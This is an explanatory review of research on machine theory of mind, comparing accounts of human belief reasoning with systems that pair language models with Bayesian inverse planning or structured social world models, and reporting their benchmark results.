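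Fei and Zhao describe a mental state as a compact summary of the relevant history. Such a summary is useful because many histories can lead to the same mental state. Ann may have been in the garden, had her back turned or been asleep on the sofa, and in each case she thinks the mug is on the table. A program that represents her belief can treat these cases alike, while one that doesn't may have to learn them separately. This is a good practical reason to represent beliefs, but it doesn't prove that a predictor must represent them.

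A network might also represent beliefs without anyone having designed it to. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind that any agent able to complete multi-step tasks implicitly contains a model of how its environment changes. That result concerns agents carrying out tasks, so it doesn't establish that a program that answers questions about Ann has a model of her mind.

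A joint model also does not have to be a single module. Chandra and colleagues assign the knowledge that walls are solid to intuitive physics rather than theory of mind, but let the two systems exchange information. Liu and colleagues describe the physical model as an anchor for the mental one, because people form and update their beliefs by perceiving physical things. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) also describes two models, one of the external world and one of people's mental states. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains the distinction, though it suggests that a mental model may emerge inside later generations of physical ones. Any of these designs could satisfy the argument, provided that the part handling Ann's beliefs has access to the information that the cabinet door is glass.

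Fei and Zhao go further and conclude that *explicit* modelling of mental states is necessary for predicting human decisions. In their experiments, language models predicted worse when either the mental or the physical half was left out. This shows that writing out both helps those models, but it doesn't rule out a network that does as well implicitly.

### Causal theories of things and people

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that human-like learning needs both intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. They call these "start-up software" because both appear early in life. By two months, infants expect objects to keep existing and not to pass through one another. Infants also expect agents to have goals and to take efficient routes to them. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether this knowledge is innate or learned.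 They emphasize that it is causal, so a child can use it in new situations.

Their example from physics is a tower of blocks. People can judge whether it will fall and what would happen if someone glued some of the blocks together or bumped the table. PhysNet, a neural network built at Facebook, matched people at judging whether towers of two to four blocks in real photographs would fall, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn this one judgment.

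In an example from psychology, one agent, A, moves towards a box while another, B, blocks the way. Most people conclude that B is hindering A. A program could reach the same conclusion with the simple rule that whoever blocks somebody's path is behaving badly. But if the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is protecting A. If A does know and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. The movements are the same each time, so the rule needs more and more exceptions. An observer who represents what is in the box, what A knows and what A wants can work out all these cases without special rules.

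This is a better argument for a causal model than the proof, because it explains why shortcuts fail when the scene changes, but it is still not conclusive. Lake and colleagues accept that a network with an enormous amount of training might approximate such reasoning without learning anything general about goals, though they doubt it would resemble human understanding. At the time, hardly anyone had tried deep networks on problems of this kind. Researchers can now test whether language models have learned the concepts or only a very long list of exceptions.

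"Theory-theory" is the idea that people understand each other through a causal theory, in which concepts such as belief and desire belong to one system. Chandra and colleagues explain that the simplest formal version is a diagram with arrows from belief and desire to action. An observer can use it for forward prediction and inverse planning, and can also change a belief or desire and ask what the person would have done instead.

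Such a diagram covers only one situation. Chandra and colleagues compare it to a circuit diagram, which is not a theory of electromagnetism. A theory of mind has to let people build a new model for each situation they meet, however many people are involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* lists three human capacities: predicting behaviour, attributing mental states, and explaining behaviour in terms of those states. Researchers have almost always assumed that these capacities are closely related and perhaps come from a single mechanism. If they are separate, people may predict one another well without reasoning about beliefs.

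### Cheaper ways to understand people

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, point out that reasoning fully about beliefs takes a lot of work. In their example, a woman reaches for the salt because she saw white grains, took them for sugar and wanted to sweeten her pie. To work this out, an observer has to connect what she saw, believed and wanted, and almost any fact might be relevant. Yet people in conversation seem to keep track of each other's thoughts quickly and with little effort.

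Their explanation is that people have two systems. One is fast but limited, and infants and perhaps some other animals share it. The other is flexible but slow, and develops later. They base this on research into number. Fourteen-month-old infants who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search for that many, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Adults still have a similar fast sense of small numbers, even though they have learned to count.

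The fast system might use what Apperly and Butterfill call registration. A person encounters an object when it comes within a region around her, roughly where she could perceive it. She registers the object at the place where she last encountered it, and an observer can predict that she will look there without having any concept of belief. For example, Ann last encountered the mug on the table, so the observer expects her to go to the table.

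Registration could explain why infants seem to pass some false-belief tests years before they can answer questions about Maxi. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, fifteen-month-olds saw a slice of watermelon move from a green box to a yellow one while an actor's view was blocked. They looked longer when she then reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to try the green one. Some psychologists suggest an even simpler explanation, that infants follow a rule such as "people look for objects where they last saw them".

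The evidence for a fast system is mixed. In one experiment that Apperly and Butterfill describe, adults were slower to say how many objects they themselves could see when a figure on the screen could see fewer, as though they couldn't help working out its view. But *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a rival explanation, that the direction of the figure's head and body merely draws people's attention. In 2025, many laboratories jointly published *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. The 703 adults in the study moved their eyes differently depending on whether an agent knew something, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. The study didn't test false beliefs.

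Much of the argument for a joint model holds even if the two-systems account is right. Registration combines where an object was with what a person has encountered, so an observer who uses it is tracking both the scene and something about the person. The account does undermine the stronger claim that predicting people always takes a full theory of beliefs and desires. But registration can't represent Ann's belief that there are no clean mugs, or her mistaking salt for sugar.

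The philosopher Kristin Andrews doubts that people need to track anything like beliefs for most predictions. Andrews's *Do Apes Read Minds* discusses predicting what people will do from the situation, what one would do oneself, stereotypes and character traits. You can expect an audience to clap at the end of a concert, or a generous friend to offer to pay, without considering what they believe. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Andrews thinks theorists missed this because they assumed that people predict behaviour the same way they explain it.

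Andrews recognises that these methods work less well when someone does something unusual. In *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*, she argues that people developed mindreading to explain anomalous behaviour. If the generous friend suddenly refuses to pay, her generosity no longer helps you predict what she'll do next, and you need to explain why she refused. So Andrews gives beliefs and desires a role, but a much smaller one than theory-theory does.

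Her objection also shows how broadly Fei and Zhao define a mental state. They include personality, social norms, roles and even the atmosphere in a room, so by their definition someone who predicts from traits and norms is already tracking mental states. This breadth makes their conclusion easier to accept, but the proof shows less about beliefs and desires in particular.

Shaun Gallagher, another philosopher, argues that when we are face to face with people, we often see anger in a face or an intention in the way somebody reaches for a glass, without first inferring a hidden cause. This is plausible for emotions and for intentions that show in movement, and philosophers who defend direct perception usually restrict it to these. But Ann's face doesn't show where she thinks the mug is. Even her reach is easy for an observer to understand partly because the observer can see what she is reaching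 for. A program that reads a written story can't see faces or objects and has only what the writer chose to describe.

### When a simpler model is enough

The objections make it hard to maintain that every social judgment needs full joint reasoning. Apperly and Butterfill cite research by Keysar and colleagues in which adults often interpreted simple instructions without considering what the speaker could see or believed, even though the speaker's perspective obviously differed from their own. A more defensible claim is that people need joint reasoning for unfamiliar or misleading cases. The table gives four versions of the kitchen scene. In each, Ann wants tea and the mug ends up in the cabinet.

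| What happened | Prediction from where the mug is | Prediction from where she usually finds it | Prediction from where she last saw it | Prediction from what she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben moved the mug while she was out | Cabinet (wrong) | Table | Table | Table |
| She watched him move it | Cabinet | Table (wrong) | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| He moved it while she was out, then phoned to tell her | Cabinet | Table (wrong) | Table (wrong) | Cabinet |
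| She saw him put it away but took it for his own mug | Cabinet (wrong) | Table | Cabinet (wrong) | Table |

Each shortcut gives the right answer in two of the four versions. One could add a rule for phone calls, but it would need exceptions for calls Ann didn't answer and calls she didn't believe. In the original false-belief scene, in the top row, an observer who represents Ann's belief makes the same prediction as one who relies on habit or on where she last saw the mug.

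Fei and Zhao say that a joint model helps most when three conditions hold: people see only part of the situation or misjudge it, what they think and feel changes what it would be sensible or proper to do, and an action means something socially as well as having a physical result. Unless all three hold, they think a simpler model may be enough. A robot hand can close around a cup without modeling anyone's beliefs, but a household robot needs to model them to decide whether to offer someone the cup. If it silently moves a misplaced bottle of medicine, the owner may not understand why the bottle is gone.

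Requiring an action to have social meaning seems too strict. When Ann is alone in the kitchen, her walk to the table communicates nothing, but an observer needs to know about her false belief to predict the walk.

They measure the value of knowing mental states by how much better a system can act when it knows them than when it knows only the physical scene. Suppose a robot can tell Ann where her mug is. Interrupting her loses 1 point, and saving her a search gains 5. If she already knows where the mug is nine times in ten, telling her every time loses 0.5 points on average, so a robot that knows only the scene should stay quiet and score 0. A robot that also knows what she believes can speak only when she needs help, and gains 0.4 points on average. If she always knew where the mug was, tracking her beliefs would not improve the robot's score.

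Practice can also make a joint model less necessary. Apperly and Butterfill suggest that a fencer who once had to work out what an opponent believed may learn to respond directly to the opponent's movements. The shortcuts that sceptics suspect language models use might work similarly.

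## Language models joined to explicit probabilistic inference

The program in the food-truck experiments couldn't read text, so researchers had to write out every parking spot, every truck and the effort of each walk in advance. A language model can read almost any story, but it may answer from shallow cues, which the program didn't use. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that combine the two. The language model turns words or video into variables, such as where Ann's mug is and what she wants, and often also estimates how likely each action is. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule to all the combinations of their values at once.

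Ying and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called NIPE. They wrote in 2023 that human-like social reasoning needs models that "robustly draw unified inferences about actions, mental states, and the world", and that such models would ideally also be interpretable and safe to deploy. Later systems differ mainly in how much their designers specified by hand.

### Early systems, 2023 and 2024

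NIPE takes as input stories about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and some trophies are behind locked doors. The rules vary between stories. In one version, for example, a key opens only doors of a different colour. GPT-3.5 translates the sentences into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for what exists in a scene, what each action requires and what it changes. NIPE discards code that doesn't run, generates a map that fits the description, and uses an ordinary search algorithm to find the shortest route to each trophy. It then infers from Alice's moves which trophy she wants, assuming softmax choice. The designers fixed the kinds of map, the planner and the assumption that people tend to prefer nearer trophies.

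Across 18 stories, NIPE's probabilities correlated with people's average ratings at 0.927, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 alone and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. Those GPT models are long out of date, but one of their mistakes shows why a planner helps. In this example, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze trophy is five, and she walks four steps south. Both models rated silver as more likely to be her goal, perhaps because it was closer to where she started. A program that plans routes rates bronze as more likely, because someone who wanted silver would have stopped a step earlier. However, NIPE infers only goals and can't represent Alice being wrong about where a trophy is.

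BIP-ALM (2024) also infers beliefs, and uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. Jin and colleagues introduced it with MMToM-QA, a test of 600 two-choice questions about people searching a simulated home, shown in video and described in text. Shi and colleagues later introduced LIMP and MuMA-ToM, another household test, whose 900 questions also ask whether one person is trying to help or hinder another. LIMP describes its variables in ordinary language, while BIP-ALM uses symbols. Both methods assume that a person's goal is to find an object and that their beliefs are about where it is.

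GPT-4o alone scored 44% on MMToM-QA, which is below chance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.7% for BIP-ALM on the same test, while *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.2%, although both ran BIP-ALM with GPT-4o. Because results for the same system differ this much, small differences between papers mean little. Both papers report that LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, against 63.6% for GPT-4o alone. Neither system did well outside the task it was designed for. On Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, Liao and colleagues found that LIMP scored 6.5% and BIP-ALM 14.5%, while GPT-4o alone scored 50%.

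### AutoToM chooses its own variables

AutoToM doesn't start with a fixed set of variables. Given a story and a question, it works as follows:

1. The language model identifies whose mind the question is about and puts the events on a timeline.
2. It names the fewest variables that might answer the question, choosing from the world state, observation, belief, action and goal. It also decides whether the question involves beliefs about beliefs.
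3. Starting with the last moment only, it proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable. AutoToM drops the implausible ones.
4. The language model estimates each link between the variables, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal.
5. AutoToM multiplies these estimates for each combination, then adds up the combinations that give the same answer.
6. If the result is too uncertain, it adds the variable that helps most. If that isn't enough, it goes back one moment and repeats the process.

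For Ann, a query in the fourth step would read roughly like this:

> Ann's goal: to make tea.
> Ann's belief: the mug is on the table.
> Statement: Ann walks to the cabinet.
> Is the statement (A) likely or (B) unlikely?

AutoToM uses the probability that the language model gives to answering "A" as the likelihood. In the earlier kitchen example, it would put this question to the model for each of the four combinations of goal and belief. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, AutoToM would reach the same joint estimate as in that example's table.

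AutoToM scores each model by U = −H − 0.02 × n and stops once U reaches −0.693. Here n is the number of hidden variables, and H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. The first model contains only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes. The language model can't determine from these whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5 and U is −0.733. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she thinks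 they are fresh rises to 0.97 and U rises to −0.195.

This rule favors confident answers, whether or not they are right. The confidence threshold is also low. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%, even if taking an earlier event into account would have changed the result.

| Test | What it asks about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
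|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where objects are and where people think they are | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | One person's beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | What someone searching a home believes and wants | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | Beliefs, helping and hindering between people | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs nested up to four deep | 50.0% | 72.5% |

Models specified by hand for each test averaged 82.7% across the five tests, only slightly better than AutoToM's 80.9%. The choice of variables matters a lot. When AutoToM had to use the same POMDP structure everywhere, its score on MuMA-ToM fell to 50.8%.

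The instructions that accompany AutoToM's queries to the language model still contain a good deal of handwritten knowledge. One assumption is that someone who wants to hinder another person is likely to move an object away from where that person wants it, which fits the households in MuMA-ToM better than it fits an office. Another is that people are likely to observe everything in the place where they are, which, taken literally, would mean that Ann can see her mug inside a closed cabinet.

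### LIRAS writes a model for each scene

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model to build even more of the probabilistic model, but not to estimate the likelihoods. Its system, LIRAS, takes written instructions and a series of pictures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, writes the rules of the scene in PDDL, decides which beliefs, goals, rewards and costs the agent might have, and reads the pictures one grid square at a time. A planning program then calculates how good each action would be for an agent with those beliefs and goals, and applies Bayes' rule.

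The researchers tested LIRAS on the 78 food-truck animations, on an astronaut who crosses different terrains to collect packages, and on mazes with keys, doors and gems. They measured how closely each system's ratings correlated with people's:

| Scene and question | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gemini writes the model, then guesses the answer | OpenAI o3 alone | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
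| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Maze: a key opens one door of its colour | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Maze: a door needs two keys | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Maze: a key opens a door of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
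| Maze: two players work together | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The second column of figures is the most informative. In this condition, Gemini wrote the same full description of the scene and the agent as for LIRAS, but answered without the inference program. On the food-truck and astronaut tasks, it did about as badly as without any written model. Having the right variables was not enough for this small model, because it couldn't do the calculation.

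Automation loses some accuracy on desires, however. The handwritten program of 2017 reached 0.91 for desires on 73 of the same food-truck animations, well above LIRAS, and did about as well as LIRAS on beliefs. o3, a reasoning model without any of this machinery, matched or slightly outperformed LIRAS on several rows of the results.

In one maze used to test LIRAS, a player walks past nearby blue keys towards one further away. If each key works only once, people think she wants gem B, since she would have taken the closer keys for any other gem. If keys are reusable, the far key could also get her through both doors to gem A, so people find A and B about equally likely. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way, while the language models alone still favoured B when keys were reusable.

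These scenes are all grids, and the instructions list every action the agent can take. Even the rule that people can't walk through buildings has to be included. Ying and colleagues note that people work out such rules from common sense.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Systems of this kind can score well on tests and still have a basic weakness. Liao and colleagues built 50 groups of stories in which a person sees an object in one place before it is moved to one of two other places. The person sees the move in only half of the versions. They asked each system where the object was and where the person thought it was.

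AutoToM with GPT-4o named the real location 99% of the time but got the person's belief right in only 57.5% of cases, the same kind of failure as in the example of Ann's mug. Explicit inference hardly helped, since GPT-4o alone got the belief right in 57% of cases. AutoToM with GPT-4o answered all four versions correctly in only 18% of the groups.

The researchers' own system, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record for each person of what they saw, did and heard, and how they learned it. It sorts the evidence in that record by whether it supports a possible answer, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. It then adjusts the likelihood from the language model:

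adjusted likelihood = min(1, original likelihood × Φ)

Φ is above 1 for supporting evidence, below 1 for contradicting evidence, and exactly 1 when the person has no relevant evidence. The rest of the Bayesian calculation stays the same. PIP-ToM's records also distinguish remarks from facts. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge when she knows it isn't, PIP-ToM records only that she said so, and treats the remark as evidence that she wants to mislead him.

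PIP-ToM got 98.5% of the beliefs right and all four versions right in 96% of the groups. With the whole story in place of the separate records, it still got every belief right when the person had seen the move, but only 22% when she hadn't. All 78 wrong answers named the object's real location, the same mistake young children make about Maxi's chocolate.

It also beat AutoToM on the established tests with the same language model and the same account of events:

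| System | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6% | 55.7% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4% | 96.7% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6% | 99.7% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4% | 98.0% | 49.7% | 87.0% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| People | 93.5% | 97.5% | 88.5% | – |

Part of this lead probably comes from handwritten rules. PIP-ToM has separate components for the different tests, and Liao and colleagues say that new kinds of mental state may need new rules and new values of Φ. Because those values are rules of thumb, the final scores may not be accurate probabilities.

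### Relationships and a robot

Two other studies from 2026 apply the same division of labour to problems where nobody can list the actions or compute the likelihoods in advance. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* keeps the structure of the model fixed and has a language model fill in its parts. Suppose two people bite from the same burrito. What this says about them depends on what else they could have done. A language model, Llama 3.3, proposes typically two to four alternatives, such as fetching a knife or walking away. It then rates how well each action satisfies the goal, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes the two people to each other. The utility of an action a is:

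U(a) = w₁ × desire × satisfaction(a) − w₂ × effort(a) − w₃ × exposure(a) × (1 − I)^γ

I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The full discomfort applies between new acquaintances and vanishes for the closest couple. The program assumes softmax choice and infers desire, effort, intimacy or two of these together from the choice.

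In the model, sharing a burrito is weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair are starving or the nearest knife is far away, and participants reasoned the same way. Across six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States, the model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at 0.987 to 0.991. Versions of the model without the relationship term, or with only that term, did not capture important parts of the pattern in those judgments.

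These correlations are not comparable with test scores. The researchers fitted the weights to participants' answers on 15 scenarios, predicted the sixteenth, and averaged across scenarios before comparing. They also changed how the model weighs some alternatives after looking at its errors. More convincingly, weights fitted only to stories about food predicted judgments about sharing beds, towels and secrets almost as well, with a correlation of 0.977. But the experiments compare only versions of the cognitive model, so they don't show whether a language model alone would have done as well.

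In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a small structure of coloured blocks together. Each had a picture, hidden from the other, of how the structure should look from their own side. The robot considered four pictures the person might have, each with a starting probability of 0.25. For each one, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and then judged how well the prediction matched what the person had done. The robot used these judgments as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Ordinary code checked that each planned move was physically possible, for example that no block would hang in the air.

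With this inference, pairs needed 5.2 steps on average, against 6.4 for the same robot without it. People's trust ratings afterwards averaged 84.9 with the inference and 81.1 without it. The study had five participants, far too few to establish differences this small. A third robot, trained by trial and error in simulation, did so badly that four of the five gave up. The inferring robot's average belief in the right picture rose after each update, but there were only two updates per task. In simulation, two of the trained programs succeeded together every time, while two language-model planners succeeded in six of ten attempts.

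### What explicit inference adds and where it fails

A program that considers every combination of beliefs and goals can't make the error of the observer who kept separate estimates of Ann's goal and her belief. Evidence that she wants tea automatically changes the program's estimate of where she thinks the mug is. The output also includes a measure of uncertainty, and anyone can look up which belief the program attributed to her.

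But the conclusions still depend on the accuracy of the input probabilities, many of which are a language model's guesses. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a tea-drinking Ann walks to the cabinet while thinking the mug is on the table at 0.4 instead of 0.1. The calculated probability that she thinks the mug is in the cabinet is then 0.69 instead of 0.9, and nothing in the arithmetic reveals the error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their language model estimates likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar.

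Adding probabilistic inference to a weak language model can lower its score. Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and it scored 37.8% on MuMA-ToM, while Qwen alone scored 48.3%. On MMToM-QA, however, AutoToM raised Qwen's score from 58.2% to 65%.

NIPE and LIRAS avoid these guesses by calculating likelihoods through planning, but they depend more on the rules of the scene being right. Later steps can't restore a fact that the language model left out. If the model misses the phone call in which Ben told Ann about the mug, the program will predict with high confidence that she will go to the table. PIP-ToM has the same problem because it starts from a list of events, and its evaluation doesn't cover lists that contain errors.

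All these systems also inherit the assumption that people act more or less sensibly on what they believe and want. AutoToM states this assumption explicitly by telling the language model that an action that doesn't fit the person's belief is very unlikely.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and desires were known. The network has separate outputs for beliefs and desires, which a user can change to see where the pedestrian would go. Because the network learns from data, nobody has to write its likelihoods by hand. But it still relies on the assumption that people take nearly the shortest route, and data on real people doesn't include labels for their beliefs.

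These methods also require a lot of computation. AutoToM with GPT-4o makes about 30 calls to the language model and uses about 11,000 tokens per question. With the smaller models on Hi-ToM, its token use rose to between 225,000 and 323,000. PIP-ToM used 33,000 to 37,000 tokens with those models on Hi-ToM, but with GPT-4o it used almost twice as many as AutoToM. A chatbot could use these methods for an occasional difficult question, but hardly for every sentence a user types.

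### Recent models on their own

Stronger language models have closed much of the gap, but unevenly. GPT-5.4, the latest of these models that Liao and colleagues tested, beats AutoToM with GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM when used alone. It matches people on MMToM-QA's belief questions but scores 49.7% on the goal questions, no better than guessing. It could tell what a person thought, but often failed to infer from her search what she was looking for. PIP-ToM raises the goal score to 91.3%.

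The Bayesian calculation may not account for all of that improvement. With GPT-4o, Liao and colleagues tried skipping it wherever a person's record pointed directly to an answer. This shortcut got every such belief question right, so the calculation added nothing there. The shortcut did worse than the full system on goal questions of this kind in MMToM-QA (66% versus 88.1%) and on questions about what one person thinks another wants (76% versus 96.7%). Careful records of who saw what seem to be enough for plain beliefs, while goals and nested beliefs benefit from joint inference.

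None of these studies ran AutoToM with GPT-5.4, so they don't show how much ordinary inverse planning would still help that model. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may need less help inferring goals.

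## Language models that write out the physical and mental state of a scene

PIP-ToM's records of who saw what were often enough to answer plain belief questions without Bayesian calculation. Other systems omit the calculation. In these systems, a language model first writes a structured state, which is a record with fixed fields for the scene and for what each person perceives, believes and wants. The same model or another one then reasons from this record in ordinary words.

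The simplest method uses only a prompt. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to identify the people and objects, organise its reasoning around beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions, and resolve any conflict between the world state and each person's belief before it answers. The model doesn't have to write any of this down, whereas the systems below all produce a readable record.

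### Social and mental world models

In AI research, a world model is a program that represents a situation and predicts how it will change. Most world models cover only physical things. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "social world model" as one that also tracks people's mental states. Such a model predicts what the other people will do next, and then the situation after everyone has acted. An AI agent can use it to anticipate the people it is talking to.

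Fei and Zhao's "mental world model" describes a scene from the outside and follows one person in it, the target. It works out what she can observe and simulates the consequences of each action she might take. Both this model and Zhou and colleagues' version are joint models, but only Fei and Zhao's separates the movement in an action from its meaning.

Other researchers use the names differently. *Embodied AI Agents* uses "mental world model" only for the part of a world model that covers minds. Liu and colleagues use "mental" and "social" interchangeably for the same kind of model.

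### S3AP: a record for each moment

Zhou and colleagues call their format S3AP, short for Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol. It divides a story into moments, and each moment has four fields: the time, the state of the world, what each person observes and what each person does. Beliefs, goals and feelings go into the observations field, with a mark to show that nobody else can observe them. For Ann's mug, the record would look roughly like this:

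| Moment | State | Ann observes | Ben observes | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Ben are in the kitchen, and the mug is on the table | Everything | Everything | Ann goes out |
| 2 | Ben is alone in the kitchen, and the mug is on the table | Nothing in the kitchen | Everything in the kitchen | Ben puts the mug in the cabinet and shuts the door |
| 3 | Ann is in the hall on her way back, and the mug is in the cabinet | Nothing in the kitchen. Private: she wants tea and thinks the mug is on the table | Everything in the kitchen | Ann comes in |

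A model asked where Ann will look can read the answer in her column. To find out why she believes the object is there, the model has to go back to the first moment, because S3AP has no separate field for memory.

A language model, which Zhou and colleagues call the parser, converts the story into this format. The parser doesn't receive the question, so it has to record whatever might matter and can't select facts that favour one answer. Its prompt includes a worked example and some rules for each test. The rules for MMToM-QA include that people don't know what is in a closed container until they look inside. Those for Hi-ToM include that characters tend to lie, and that what a character tells others doesn't change what he believes. The prompt for answering the questions adds no such rules, so some of the improvement may come from the rules and not from the format.

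Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on five tests. Each model reasoned step by step about the original story, both with and without a record written by o3. The record helped in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and test. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | Average of seven models | Average with o3's record | o1 alone | o1 with o3's record | o3 alone | o3 with its own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
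| ToMi | 87.3 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| ParaToMi (ToMi reworded) | 83.7 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| Hi-ToM | 74.9 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| FANToM | 38.5 | 49.6 | 41.5 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| MMToM-QA | 57.0 | 59.8 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 73.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 51% improvement over o1 on FANToM, where people join and leave a conversation. The 51% is relative; o1's score rose from 0.415 to 0.623, or by about 21 percentage points. The score counts only conversations in which the model answers every question correctly.

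o1 also had help from a stronger model. When o1 wrote its own record, it reached only 52.8% on FANToM, a little below what o3 scored without any record. On ToMi, ParaToMi and Hi-ToM, simply asking o3 would have worked better than giving o3's record to o1. But o3 itself gained almost ten points on FANToM from its own record, so the improvement there isn't only borrowed ability.

Three of the five combinations in which the record didn't help were on Hi-ToM, where the average gain is small enough to be due to chance. Beliefs nested four deep may not fit well into a format with one observations field per person.

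The content of the record matters more than its layout. On 100 ParaToMi questions, GPT-4o scored 85% without a record, 88% with one in a computer-readable format and 89% with the same content as a bulleted list. A model also has to be capable enough to use a record. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the two smallest gained one or two points from o3's records, while the two largest gained 13 or 14.

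Many of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the records. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 ParaToMi questions that o1 had answered wrongly using its own records. In about 80% of them, the record misrepresented the social situation, for example who had seen what. o1 reasoned badly from a sound record in only 8%. The answering model also has the original story, so it can sometimes get the right answer despite a faulty record, and a right answer doesn't show that it used the record.

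### Adding the record only when the model gets stuck

A model may not need a record for every question. In *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on stories about beliefs. The model usually began well, but when it had to track several people over several moments, it often mixed up what was true with what somebody believed. It then wrote words such as "tricky" and "confused", and sometimes repeated the same reasoning. Across 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the reasoning behind the wrong ones was longer and contained more of these words.

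In their method, a program pauses the language model whenever one of 15 such words appears, inserts the current state of the people and objects from a written world model, and then lets the language model continue. For Ann's mug, the program would insert that the mug is in the cabinet and that Ann, who was out of the room, still thinks it is on the table.

On Hi-ToM, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 69.3% to 76.7%, with at most three interruptions per question. The model also used a third fewer tokens, even counting those used to write the world model. With up to five interruptions, the score reached 79.3%. Interrupting at ordinary words such as "wait" or "alternatively" helped less, with scores of 72.7% and 74.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from inserting the state at all, and a smaller part from choosing a good moment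 to insert it.

The effect almost disappeared in a stronger model of similar size. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode gained nothing on ToMi, 0.7 points on Hi-ToM and 1.7 on ExploreToM, a test whose stories include secrets and distractions. However, it used fewer tokens on all three tests.

### Predicting a conversation one step ahead

The same kind of record can help an agent that takes part in a conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' method, Foresee and Act, the agent drafts an action, and a social world model predicts the next state, including how the other person might interpret the action. The agent then revises its draft. For example, if Ben is about to say "I tidied up", the model might predict that Ann will still not know where her mug is, so Ben could add that it is in the cabinet.

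They tried this in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters talk while each pursues a private goal. An evaluator scores how well the agent achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. They ran 100 simulations from a difficult set, with GPT-4o always as the partner. Most combinations of agent and world model scored higher than the agent alone, by up to 18%, but some scored about the same or worse.

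A model that did better as an agent didn't necessarily make better predictions for other agents. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent without help and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but agents did about equally well with either as their world model (6.34 and 6.36).

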